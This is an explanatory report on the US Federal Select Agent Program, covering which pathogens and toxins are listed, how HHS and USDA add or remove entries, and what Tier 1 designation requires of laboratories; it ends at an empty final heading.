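# The US select agent lists: what is on them, how they are reviewed, and what Tier 1 means

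## What are the select agent lists, and what is on them?

The select agent lists are the United States government's legal lists of microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public, animal or plant health. The listed items, called select agents and toxins, include the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus and the plant poison ricin. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed item must register with the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) unless an exclusion or exemption applies. According to the program's *About Us* page, there were 230 registered institutions, known as registered entities, in 2024. They were a mix of academic, commercial, non-profit and government laboratories.

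Listing matters because little else in this field has legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found no single overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those in the select agent program. Work with an unlisted microbe falls under a mixture of other federal law, guidance and self-governance. Laboratories therefore have good reason to know exactly what the lists cover, and much of the regulatory text is devoted to defining this.

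### From transfers to possession

The first list grew out of a fraud case. In 1995 a microbiologist bought three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, by misrepresenting the reasons for the purchase. The microbiologist was convicted of mail and wire fraud, but Congress worried about how easily people could obtain dangerous organisms legally. It responded with Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list agents and toxins that could threaten public health, register institutions, and set procedures and safety requirements for transfers between them. HHS gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The controls applied only to transfers, so a laboratory that kept an agent but never transferred it did not have to register.

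That changed after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain people from access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 (the Bioterrorism Act) then extended federal control to possession and use, and to agricultural threats. One part, codified as *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires the HHS secretary to maintain a list by regulation and to consider criteria such as contagiousness and the availability of treatment. Another part, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, gives the Department of Agriculture (USDA) a parallel duty for threats to animals, plants and their products.

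FSAP dates its present form to 2003, and two offices run it together. CDC's Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance handles agents that cause disease in people. The Division of Agricultural Select Agents and Toxins, part of USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), handles those that cause disease in animals and plants. Agents that threaten both people and animals are called overlap agents, and both USDA and CDC's parent department, HHS, list them. Of all registered entities, 84 percent register with CDC and the rest with APHIS. Which office leads an inspection depends on what the institution holds. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The FBI runs a security risk assessment on every individual before that person may work with a select agent.

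### The 63 entries

The lists in force since 16 January 2025 have 63 entries, which the Federal Select Agent Program numbers consecutively in *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025). The legal text of the lists is in three separate parts of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the official compilation of agency rules.

| Group | Entries | Regulation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS only | 36 | 42 CFR 73.3 | Ebolavirus, *Yersinia pestis*, ricin |
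| Overlap (HHS and USDA) | 8 | 42 CFR 73.4 and 9 CFR part 121 | *Bacillus anthracis*, Nipah virus, Rift Valley fever virus |
| USDA, animals | 13 | 9 CFR part 121 | Foot-and-mouth disease virus, African swine fever virus |
| USDA, plants | 6 | 7 CFR part 331 | *Ralstonia solanacearum*, *Xanthomonas oryzae* |

The HHS-only group is the largest and the most mixed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins* lists 36 entries. Nine are toxins: abrin, botulinum neurotoxins, conotoxins, diacetoxyscirpenol, ricin, saxitoxin, staphylococcal enterotoxins, T-2 toxin and tetrodotoxin. Their sources include castor beans, moulds and marine snails. Of the other 27 entries, 21 are viruses and six are bacteria. Most of the viruses cause haemorrhagic fevers, encephalitis or pox diseases. Two entries cover laboratory-made viruses, namely reconstructed forms of the 1918 pandemic influenza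 virus and hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and Covid-19.

Four of the eight overlap entries are bacteria and four are viruses. Besides the anthrax bacterium, they include *Burkholderia mallei* and *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, which cause glanders and melioidosis, and Hendra virus, which passes from horses to people.

USDA's animal list mostly covers livestock and poultry diseases, such as swine fevers, sheep and goat pox, avian influenza and Newcastle disease. It still includes rinderpest virus, although the cattle disease it caused no longer exists in the wild, just as the HHS list still includes smallpox. The plant list is short and covers bacteria, fungi and fungus-like organisms, several of which attack staple crops such as rice, maize and potatoes. APHIS's *Biennial Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) last amended the USDA lists. It is the companion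 to the HHS rule of the same day.

An asterisk on the official list marks the Tier 1 entries, which the agencies judge to carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the most serious consequences. No plant pathogens are in Tier 1.

The total appears to have stayed at 63 since the removal of five entries, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* names. The only list change in the program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025), its notices to laboratories, is the one that took effect that January. As of February 2026 the HHS regulation had last been amended in December 2024, and in mid-2026 the program's website still gave the total as 63. CDC published a proposal on 8 September 2026, but it concerns paperwork. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a compliance-training company,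 CDC wants a dedicated form for reporting select agents found in places not registered to hold them. There have been at least 100 such discoveries since 2003, some in samples left behind by departed staff or labelled with obsolete names.

### Why 63 is not a count of species

The agencies list whatever unit suits the purpose, which may be a species, a strain or a toxin. Smallpox has two entries, one for variola major virus and one for variola minor, which causes a milder form of the disease. Botulism also has two, because HHS lists the neurotoxins separately from the bacteria that make them. *Bacillus anthracis* and its weakened Pasteur strain have separate entries.

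Some entries cover several agents or toxins. HHS changed "Ebola virus" to "Ebolavirus", the name of the whole genus, in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule behind the current HHS list. In the same rule, HHS confirmed that any virus classified in the genus is subject to the rules. Five subtypes of staphylococcal enterotoxin share one entry. The conotoxin entry is a chemical pattern instead of a name, and at least six known toxins fit it. The five South American haemorrhagic fever viruses count as five entries, although the program's website groups them under a common heading.

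A change in the total therefore doesn't reliably show whether the government is regulating more or less. If HHS merged the two smallpox entries, for example, the total would fall by one, but the same viruses would still be regulated.

### How far an entry reaches

Nine of the entries name a species or other large group but exclude its milder or less worrying members. An exclusion takes a strain, form or quantity of a listed item outside the rules altogether. The footnotes to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* set out the exclusions.

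| Entry | What the agencies exclude |
|---|---|
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | Madariaga virus, formerly the South American genotype |
| Monkeypox virus | Clade II |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus | All subtypes except IAB and IC |
| Avian influenza virus | Low pathogenic strains |
| Newcastle disease virus | Strains that do not meet the definition of virulent |
| *Mycoplasma capricolum* | All subspecies except *capripneumoniae* |
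| *Mycoplasma mycoides* | All subspecies except *mycoides* small colony |
| *Ralstonia solanacearum* | All subspecies except race 3, biovar 2 |
| *Sclerophthora rayssiae* | All subspecies except var. *zeae* |

The exclusions apply only if the person or institution holding the material can verify that it belongs to the excluded type, which can be difficult. For example, FSAP treats a Newcastle disease virus as virulent if it scores 0.7 or more on an index measured in day-old chicks, or if part of one of its proteins has a sequence consistent with virulent strains. Failing to find such a sequence does not by itself show that the virus is not virulent.

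Other exclusions depend on the state of the material rather than its lineage. HHS does not regulate an agent in its natural environment unless someone has intentionally introduced, cultivated, collected or extracted it. Plague bacteria in wild rodents in the American West, for example, are excluded until someone collects them. Dead organisms and non-toxic forms of toxins are also excluded, but a laboratory that inactivates an agent must use a validated procedure and confirm the result with a viability test. Hospitals have seven days after a patient's care ends to decontaminate the resulting waste or send it for destruction. Small quantities of toxins are excluded as well.

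### Monkeypox virus as a worked example

Monkeypox virus has two main variants, or clades: clade I (formerly the Congo Basin or Central African clade) and clade II (formerly the West African clade). Clade I is a select agent. HHS excluded clade II in 2012, so FSAP does not regulate samples that a laboratory has typed as clade II. Untyped monkeypox virus also counts as a select agent, because the laboratory cannot show that the exclusion applies.

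FSAP issued guidance to this effect during the 2022 mpox outbreak, when the diagnostic tests in use did not distinguish between the clades. Clade II virus caused the outbreak, so diagnostic laboratories were handling as a select agent a virus that a further test would have shown was not subject to the rules.

In January 2024 HHS proposed to rename the entry to "Mpox virus (clade I)", following the World Health Organization's decision to call the disease mpox. HHS dropped the proposal in the final rule that December, explaining that international experts had renamed the disease and the virus's variants, but not the virus itself. FSAP also does not designate other select agents by clade, and the regulations use exclusions for variants that deserve different treatment. HHS also recognised that the new name would have "implications beyond a change in nomenclature".

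The consistency argument is imperfect, since the list names two individual subtypes of tick-borne encephalitis virus. The last reason is stronger. HHS did not explain its implications, but they follow from the drafting. An entry limited to clade I would arguably have left an untyped sample unregulated until someone showed it was clade I. With a broad entry and an exclusion, the holder must type the sample before treating it as excluded. HHS did update the exclusion to refer to clade II, but this changed nothing for laboratories.

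### Excluded strains and exempt laboratories

Three commenters on the 2024 proposal wanted clade I removed from the list as well. One argued that listing it could restrict early detection through wastewater and burden healthcare facilities, particularly in communities with few resources. HHS replied that it would need more data to support removing it and would consider the comments at its next review. It added that diagnostic laboratories already have an exemption.

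Exemptions and exclusions both spare a laboratory from registering, but an exemption frees a particular holder or use from some or all of the requirements while the agent stays regulated. For example, a diagnostic laboratory that finds clade I monkeypox virus, a select agent, in a patient's sample need not register if it secures the sample, destroys it and reports the finding. It would no longer meet those conditions if it kept the virus for research.

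Exclusion, on the other hand, applies to the material. HHS may exclude an attenuated strain (one that has lost some or all of its power to cause disease) or a toxin modified to be less potent if it determines that the strain or toxin does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant sends a written request with supporting scientific information, HHS answers in writing, and the exclusion takes effect when the applicant receives notice. FSAP then publishes the exclusion on its website. If HHS refuses the request, the applicant can ask it to reconsider.

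A weakened strain can still be a select agent. The Pasteur strain of anthrax, for example, has its own entry on the list. An excluded strain becomes a select agent again if anyone manipulates it in a way that restores or enhances its virulence.

### When genetic material counts

The rules also cover some genetic material, even if a laboratory holds no listed organism or toxin. HHS regulates nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. It also regulates recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or laboratory system can make the toxin from them. A genetically modified listed agent remains a listed agent.

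In each case, the material is regulated for what it can do, so a fragment of a listed virus's genome that cannot give rise to infectious virus is not a select agent. One commenter in 2024 thought this too narrow. Citing progress in reverse genetics, the technique of recovering a virus from its genetic sequence, the commenter asked FSAP to consider overseeing nucleic acids that could be used "in part or in whole" to create select agents. HHS accepted that newer technologies are making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically, but it made no change and said only that it would review the risks further.

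Fragments fall under a separate system, the screening of orders placed with companies that make synthetic DNA, where the select agent list is no longer central. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from HHS's preparedness arm, ASPR, federal guidance from 2010 recommended that suppliers look for stretches of 200 base pairs or more unique to select agents or to agents under export control. HHS's revised guidance covered any sequence that contributes to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated agent. A White House framework followed in 2024, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page records that an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone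 else?* reports that suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more to qualify for certification, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, not FSAP, will maintain the list of sequences of concern. The policy takes full force in October 2027 and binds only recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers who sell to them. The select agent rules also apply to privately funded laboratories, which must register before they take delivery of DNA capable of producing a listed virus.

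## How does an agent get on or off the list?

An agent joins or leaves the select agent lists when HHS or USDA amends its regulations. Congress set the criteria each department must consider and required both to review and republish their lists at least every two years. The last two reviews took far longer than that, and at the end of one, the departments dropped every removal they had proposed.

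### The criteria

The two departments apply similar criteria, except that USDA must also consider the effect of listing on research.

| Subject | HHS must consider | USDA must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The effect of exposure on human health | The effect on the health of animals or plants, and on how well producers can make and sell goods that come from them |
| Spread | How contagious the agent is and how it reaches people | How pathogenic or toxic it is and how it reaches animals or plants |
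| Countermeasures | Whether effective drugs and vaccines are available | Whether effective drugs and preventive measures are available |
| Research | No equivalent | Whether listing would do substantial harm to research on solutions to the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent unlisted |
| Other | Anything else the secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people | Anything else the secretary considers appropriate to protect animals, plants or their products |

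Congress added the research test in the 2018 Farm Bill. The test is hard to meet because the harm to research must be substantial and must also substantially outweigh the risk. It is only one of the factors USDA has to consider, so the department doesn't have to remove an agent that meets it.

HHS divides its criteria into more specific ones, which for the 2024 rule included the case fatality rate, long-term health effects, the rate of transmission, existing immunity and the burden on the health care system. The law does not assign weights to the criteria or set a threshold for listing an agent, so two reviews can apply the same criteria to the same agent and reach opposite results, as happened with *Brucella*.

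### From committee to final rule

CDC runs the HHS review with advice from the Intragovernmental Select Agents and Toxins Technical Advisory Committee (ISATTAC). Its members are federal employees from CDC, the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration, USDA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense and other bodies. CDC also uses Homeland Security's assessments of which agents pose a material threat.

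USDA has an agricultural counterpart, Ag-ISATTAC. APHIS explained in its January 2024 proposed rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*, that it does not propose a change until this committee recommends one. Two commenters had asked APHIS to delist the regulated type of *Ralstonia solanacearum*, a plant bacterium, but the agency did not pursue the idea because the committee had not recommended it.

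In each of the last three reviews, HHS began the public stage with an advance notice asking for views on particular agents before it committed to any changes. HHS then publishes a proposed rule with the exact changes and the reasons for them, and the public usually has 60 days to comment. It answers the comments in the final rule, which takes effect some weeks later. HHS and USDA publish companion rules on the same day, partly because both regulate the overlap agents. If HHS drops an overlap agent, USDA can still keep it.

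Comments influence the result, but the departments do not count them as votes. HHS listed the SARS virus even though all ten commenters objected when it first proposed the listing in 2009.

### The 2012 changes

The review that ended in October 2012 changed more entries than the two that followed. The final rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), added three viruses and removed or excluded 13 agents and toxins. A 2010 executive order had directed HHS to consider shortening the list.

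The additions were SARS-CoV, the virus behind the 2002–03 SARS outbreak, and two haemorrhagic fever viruses, Lujo and Chapare. SARS had caused more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths, and there was no vaccine or proven treatment. HHS listed SARS-CoV partly because it had stopped circulating in people, so the population probably had little immunity. The ten objectors of 2009 had argued that the cost of registration would drive expert researchers away from important work.

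There was little evidence on the other two viruses. Lujo virus had killed about 80 percent of the people known to have caught it, but that figure came from a small number of recent reports. Some commenters saw no valid evidence that terrorists could use either virus effectively. HHS replied that both had caused severe disease and resembled haemorrhagic fever viruses already on the list, and that it could reassess them as more became known.

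When SARS-CoV was listed, CDC believed that 119 institutions held it and that 42 of them were not registered with FSAP. Holders had until 4 December 2012 to notify CDC. Unregistered holders had until April 2013 to meet all the requirements, unless they destroyed their stocks or transferred them to a registered entity.

HHS's reasons for the 13 removals and exclusions fall into four groups.

| Main reason | Removed or excluded in 2012 |
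|---|---|
| Little or no spread between people, and treatment available | Herpes B virus; *Rickettsia rickettsii* (Rocky Mountain spotted fever) |
| Disease often mild, or no significant outbreaks | *Coccidioides* fungi (valley fever); Flexal virus |
| Less dangerous type of a virus that stayed on the list | South American eastern equine encephalitis virus; West African monkeypox virus; Central European tick-borne encephalitis virus; Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus subtypes ID and IE |
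| Toxin not shown to pose a severe threat to people | *Clostridium perfringens* epsilon toxin; Shigatoxins; Shiga-like proteins; most conotoxins; staphylococcal enterotoxins other than types A to E |

HHS had proposed to keep several of these, including *R. rickettsii*, epsilon toxin and the Shigatoxins, but removed them after commenters made a scientific case for doing so. For epsilon toxin, HHS accepted that there were no known human cases and that the original listing had relied on rodent tests that might not reflect the danger to people.

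### Proposed in 2016, dropped in 2017

In January 2016 the two departments proposed removing a total of nine agents. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2016) named six. USDA also named six, including three of the same agents.

| Agent | Who proposed removal in 2016 | Status since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Coxiella burnetii* (Q fever) | HHS | Listed |
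| *Rickettsia prowazekii* (epidemic typhus) | HHS | Listed |
| *Bacillus anthracis* Pasteur strain | HHS and USDA | Listed |
| *Brucella abortus* | HHS and USDA | Removed |
| *Brucella suis* | HHS and USDA | Removed |
| *Brucella melitensis* | HHS | Removed |
| *Peronosclerospora philippinensis* (a maize disease) | USDA | Removed |
| *Sclerophthora rayssiae* (a maize disease) | USDA | Listed |
| *Phoma glycinicola* (a soybean disease) | USDA | Listed |

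ISATTAC had recommended all six of the HHS removals. It noted that antibiotics work against Q fever, typhus and brucellosis, and that the Pasteur strain lacks the genes for anthrax toxin. HHS also concluded, citing information from Homeland Security, that neither *C. burnetii* nor *R. prowazekii* poses a severe threat to public health and safety, which is the legal test for being on the list.

A year later both departments dropped their proposed changes to the list. HHS's final rule in the Federal Register (2017) left the entries as they were and instead changed the toxin limits and the rules on inactivation. It explained in one sentence that, after considering experts' technical input, public comments and the recommendations of federal advisory groups, HHS had decided not to finalise the changes "at this time". APHIS's companion rule (2017) gave nearly the same explanation, although 18 of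 the 24 comments USDA received had supported its proposal.

Neither department gave a reason for any individual agent or identified the advice that had changed its mind. HHS may have had a good reason to keep *C. burnetii*, such as the history of weapons research it had cited in 2012. But it had just concluded that the bacterium failed the legal test, and it did not withdraw or correct that finding. In 2020 it asked the public again about *C. burnetii*, *R. prowazekii* and the Pasteur strain, and in 2024 it again kept all three without explaining each decision.

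### Adding agents between reviews

An agency can add an agent quickly through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has answered public comments. HHS did this in September 2016 for *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, a close relative of the anthrax bacterium. Scientists had isolated it from great apes with an anthrax-like disease in several African countries. According to HHS, CDC wanted to regulate the bacterium while its distribution still appeared limited. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel (FESAP), a separate group of government advisers, had recommended listing it.

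HHS used the same route on 17 November 2021 for SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses, the laboratory-made hybrids on its list. The restriction was in force for more than 15 months before HHS completed the usual process by issuing the final rule on 3 March 2023. HHS used the slower route for the original SARS virus, and more than three years passed between proposal and listing.

The departments have not used this shortcut for the removals described here. That makes some sense, because omitting a dangerous agent from the list could do more harm than keeping a harmless one on it. But it also means the delays mainly affect laboratories working with agents that the experts no longer consider a severe threat.

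### *Brucella*: same criteria, opposite answers

Brucellosis is mainly a disease of livestock and wildlife, but people can catch it from infected animals or animal products. Three species of *Brucella* were overlap agents. HHS decided to keep them in 2012, when nobody commented on them, and to remove them in 2024. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), the January proposal, goes through the department's criteria one at a time.

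| HHS criterion | Reasons to keep, 2012 | Reasons to remove, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on human health | None given beyond infectiousness | Usually a mild, flu-like illness; 1 to 2 percent of untreated patients die |
| Contagiousness and transfer | Highly infectious, with a low infectious dose | No sign of spread between people through casual contact |
| Drugs and vaccines | No human vaccine available in the United States | Antibiotics work |
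| Other | Ease of production | Long incubation and low mortality make the bacteria less attractive as weapons |

The two sets of reasons are compatible. In 2012 HHS gave most weight to how easily *Brucella* infects people. In 2024 it still accepted that the infectious dose is low, but gave most weight to how rarely the infection kills people or spreads further. It did not cite a new drug or a change in the bacteria. One of the species, *B. suis*, was among the first biological weapons the United States developed, in the 1950s, but the proposal noted that scientists have since identified far more potent pathogens.

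Public pressure had also grown. HHS received 335 comments on its 2020 advance notice, and 325 of them supported removing at least one species. Most of these, 286, concerned cattle and wildlife and asked for the removal of *B. abortus* so that researchers could develop better livestock vaccines, diagnostics and other control methods. COGR, an association of research institutions, supported removing all three species for similar reasons. APHIS (2024) also stressed the benefits for vaccine and diagnostic research when it announced the final decision. However, the technical reasons in its proposal were about animal health, such as modern farming practices that limit the spread of disease between farms. The proposal did not set out a calculation under the Farm Bill test.

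In 2020, some comments favoured keeping the bacteria on the list (four according to the proposal, two according to the final rule). One commenter warned that *Brucella* was the infection clinical laboratories most often reported their staff catching at work, and that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures if the bacteria left the list. HHS answered that the disease is easy to recognise and treat and is seldom fatal. This was a fair reply about severity, but it did not address the loss of reports.

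The three species left the list on 16 January 2025, nine years after HHS, on ISATTAC's advice, had proposed removing them. Federal guidance still recommends the same high-containment laboratories for work with *Brucella*, and USDA's programme to eradicate brucellosis in livestock continues under a different law.

### African horse sickness: severity or likely use?

USDA removed African horse sickness virus on the same day. Biting insects and other arthropods carry this often fatal virus between horses. One commenter objected that arthropods that can carry it live in the United States, that many infected animals die and that no vaccine is available there. Officials would have to identify the virus type in an outbreak, then buy a matching vaccine from abroad, which could take months.

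APHIS agreed that the disease is life-threatening, but replied that the legal criteria also include whether someone is likely to use the pathogen for bioterrorism and what would happen if they did. The agency thought deliberate use unlikely because the virus depends on arthropods to spread. It also noted that vaccines exist abroad and that USDA has emergency plans for foreign animal diseases.

APHIS's point about likely use is reasonable, although the criteria do not mention terrorism and the department had to infer its relevance from the purpose of the law. Its answer on vaccines was weaker, because a general emergency plan does not shorten the wait for a matching vaccine. HHS had given less weight to likely use in 2012, when it listed Lujo and Chapare viruses despite objections that there was no valid evidence for it. Doubts about terrorist use were therefore a reason for one department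 to remove an agent but did not stop the other from adding two.

The 2024 HHS rule also shows that the department explains much less when it leaves an agent off the list. HHS declined to add four hantaviruses, citing limited evidence of spread between people. When a commenter asked why H2N2 influenza, which caused the 1957 pandemic, was not on the list, HHS described its review process but gave no reason specific to the virus.

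### Is the review really biennial?

The law requires HHS and USDA to review and republish their lists at least every two years. The last three HHS reviews were much further apart than that.

| Advance notice | Proposed rule | Final rule | Time since previous final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | October 2011 | 5 October 2012 | Not compared |
| February 2015 | January 2016 | 19 January 2017 | 4 years 3 months |
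| March 2020 | January 2024 | 17 December 2024 | Almost 8 years |

In 2017 USDA called its review the fourth since the 2002 law. A strict two-year cycle would have produced about seven by then.

The law requires the departments to republish the list every two years as well as review it. USDA defends its timing by saying that it "initiated" the latest review within two years of completing the previous one, but that standard lets a review last any length of time. The claim may well be true, as the sources cited in USDA's 2024 proposal include web pages that staff consulted in October 2017, nine months after the 2017 rule. HHS would struggle to meet even USDA's standard for the previous review, because it later described its February 2015 notice as having initiated that review, more than two years after the 2012 rule.

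Some of the latest delay arose because the 2024 proposals combined changes to the list with new biosafety and reporting requirements. HHS eventually split them into two rules to avoid holding up the list any longer. The Federal Select Agent Program said that December that the second was still under deliberation.

As of early December 2026, neither department appears to have announced a new review of the list, although the committees could begin work without a public notice. By USDA's standard, the next review has to start by 17 December 2026. HHS has said it may consider dividing the list into more tiers at that review.

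### The case against a list

A commenter on the 2024 proposal argued that a list can no longer deal with unknown or engineered biological threats. The commenter wanted FSAP to give more weight to transmissibility and move from a "list-based" programme to a "tiered, risk-based" one. In the final rule in the Federal Register, HHS replied that it already considers contagiousness and that the statute requires it to maintain a list.

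HHS is right about the law, but the reply doesn't settle whether a list is a good idea. A list's main advantage is certainty, which matters when unregistered possession can bring criminal penalties. It can also cover some engineered organisms, such as chimeric coronaviruses. The objection is much stronger for a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list, because HHS cannot add it until somebody has recognised and described it. An interim final rule shortens only the wait after that point.

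Current reform proposals go beyond the select agent rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that each part of the US system notices only the threats that its existing tools can handle, and that piecemeal fixes will not solve this. In 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body that includes members of Congress, unanimously recommended putting biosecurity work under one dedicated institution. Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would take a first step by requiring the White House to identify gaps in oversight and plan how to consolidate it, possibly in a new agency. The section would not itself replace the list or change the criteria for getting on it.

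## What makes an agent Tier 1, and what follows from it?

Fifteen of the 63 entries are in Tier 1. The label affects how much security a laboratory with the agent needs and how closely it must watch its staff, but not whether the agent belongs on the list.

### The order of July 2010

The tiers come from *Executive Order 13546*, which President Barack Obama signed on 2 July 2010, and not from the Bioterrorism Act. The White House fact sheet *Executive Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* gives two reasons for the order. Facilities and funding for select agent work had grown since 2001, and the person behind that year's anthrax letters had probably been a US government researcher. The FBI had concluded that an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax sent the letters. The scientist died in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges.

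That conclusion pointed to a weakness in the existing rules. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) lists the grounds on which the government can refuse someone access to select agents, including felony convictions, unlawful drug use and ties to terrorist organisations. A scientist with a clean record would pass, whatever their intentions.

Obama's order also noted that several departments inspected the same laboratories under different rules, and that the resulting cost and complexity could discourage legitimate research. It therefore called for tighter security around a few agents and, if possible, less regulation elsewhere. HHS and USDA were to designate a Tier 1 subset, explore "graded protection" within it (security matched to each laboratory's circumstances) and consider shortening the select agent list. They had 27 months to issue final rules, and published them on 5 October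 2012, three days late.

To qualify for Tier 1, an agent must present "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with most significant potential for mass casualties", or for devastating the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. An agent can therefore qualify without being dangerous to people, which is why Tier 1 includes livestock viruses.

The order also created FESAP, the government's expert panel on select agent security, to recommend which agents should go into Tier 1. HHS and USDA co-chair it, and its other members come from 13 departments and offices, including Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Security agencies make up a larger share of its members than of ISATTAC's.

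### How the panel assessed the agents

According to *Federal Panel Selects Tier 1 Agents* in Occupational Health & Safety, a trade magazine, FESAP scored all 82 agents and toxins then under consideration. Biologists judged the harm each agent could do to health and the economy. Experts from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice then judged the risk of deliberate misuse, including whether anyone had weaponized the agent and whether hostile states or groups had shown interest in it. Agents that scored highly on both met the standard for Tier 1.

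HHS published FESAP's 20 criteria in the Federal Register in 2012, after commenters on the proposed rule asked to see them. They fall roughly into five groups.

| Subject | Criteria | What FESAP considered |
|---|---|---|
| Access and spread | 5 | How easily someone could obtain, produce, modify or release the agent, and how readily it passes on |
| Harm to health | 5 | The dose needed, the illness caused, and likely deaths with and without treatment |
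| Defences | 4 | Immunity, detection, diagnosis and countermeasures |
| Persistence | 2 | Survival in the environment and the chance of recurrence |
| Wider costs | 4 | The burden on health systems, economic losses, clean-up and long-term consequences |

HHS did not publish weights or scores for individual agents. Outsiders can see what FESAP asked but can't check how it reached its answers, especially about hostile interest, where the evidence is presumably secret.

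### From 11 agents to 15

FESAP recommended 11 agents and HHS designated 11, but the two sets differ slightly. FESAP counted botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it as one item, and it included foot-and-mouth disease virus. HHS counted the toxin and the bacteria separately and left foot-and-mouth disease virus to USDA. In the companion rule, APHIS (2012) designated that virus and rinderpest, so Tier 1 began with 13 entries. Rinderpest was not among FESAP's recommendations as the magazine reported them.

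| Group | Tier 1 since 2012 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| HHS only | Ebola virus, Marburg virus, variola major virus, variola minor virus, *Francisella tularensis* (tularaemia), *Yersinia pestis*, botulinum neurotoxins, botulinum-producing species of *Clostridium* | *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis* |
| Overlap | *Bacillus anthracis*, *Burkholderia mallei*, *Burkholderia pseudomallei* | Nipah virus |
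| USDA, animals | Foot-and-mouth disease virus, rinderpest virus | None |

HHS listed *B. cereus* biovar *anthracis*, a relative of the anthrax bacterium, by interim final rule, making it the fourteenth Tier 1 agent. Nipah virus became the fifteenth in January 2025, and the Federal Select Agent Program's official list still has 15 Tier 1 entries.

The order's request for a shorter list also had some effect. Besides the HHS removals described earlier, USDA dropped ten agents outright in 2012, including bluetongue virus and the agent of mad cow disease. Wells and colleagues put the combined list at 66 after these changes. FESAP had also recommended removing T-2 toxin and diacetoxyscirpenol once the government confirmed that other controls covered them, but HHS kept both because they are acutely toxic and have no specific antidote.

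### What a Tier 1 laboratory has to do

Every registered entity must have a security plan, a biosafety plan, an incident response plan and a named Responsible Official who is accountable for compliance. Entities that hold Tier 1 agents have extra duties.

| Subject | Every registered entity | Tier 1 holders also |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | FBI security risk assessment, renewed every three years | The employer's own suitability assessment before access, then continuing assessment |
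| Physical security | Measures based on a risk assessment of the site | At least three barriers, one of them monitored, and an intrusion detection system |
| Emergency response | A written plan, with procedures for alerting law enforcement | Guards or police within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until they arrive |
| Information security | Controls on access to registered space and select agent records | Procedures to maintain security if access systems fail |
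| Health | Biosafety measures suited to the agent | An occupational health programme for people with access |
| Training | Security, biosafety and incident response | An annual briefing on insider threats |

The suitability assessment is the most direct response to the anthrax letters. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) describes it as screening before access, followed by observation, self-reporting and reports from colleagues. HHS lets each institution design its own programme. It had proposed requiring staff to be "trustworthy" and to uphold the integrity of science, but dropped this after commenters called it subjective and hard to enforce. Some commenters also feared that assessments would conflict with privacy laws or union contracts. The final wording requires a procedure but doesn't define who is suitable, which avoids an unworkable national test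 but allows two institutions to judge the same person differently.

An institution registered for a Tier 1 agent has the Tier 1 duties even if it does not possess the agent. One commenter asked HHS to exempt such institutions, and HHS refused.

Tier 1 reporting rules also apply to laboratories outside the program. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a Tier 1 agent in a sample must notify FSAP immediately, even if it is exempt from registration. Since 2012 HHS has limited this immediate notice to Tier 1 agents, although laboratories must still report other select agents they identify. All registered entities must report a theft, loss or release, whatever the agent's tier.

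In 2012, diagnostic laboratories worried that the new rules would make it harder to keep reference stocks for testing. HHS suggested using weakened strains it had already excluded from regulation. Any laboratory that kept permanent stocks of a Tier 1 agent would have to meet the full requirements.

Commenters asked HHS to grade the Tier 1 requirements according to the work a laboratory does. HHS said it generally agreed with their concerns but kept the same minimum standards, saying that holders were already meeting them. The limited flexibility comes from rules that set a result and let the laboratory choose the method, as with the 15-minute response.

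The two smallpox viruses have additional requirements. Anyone with unescorted access to them needs a Top Secret clearance. HHS had planned to require this of everyone with access, but narrowed the rule because it would have excluded foreign collaborators such as World Health Organization staff. Commenters suggested moving smallpox from Tier 1 to a separate category. HHS answered that this would add complexity without improving security, although the extra rules for smallpox already amount to a separate category in practice.

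### Why plague but not Lassa fever?

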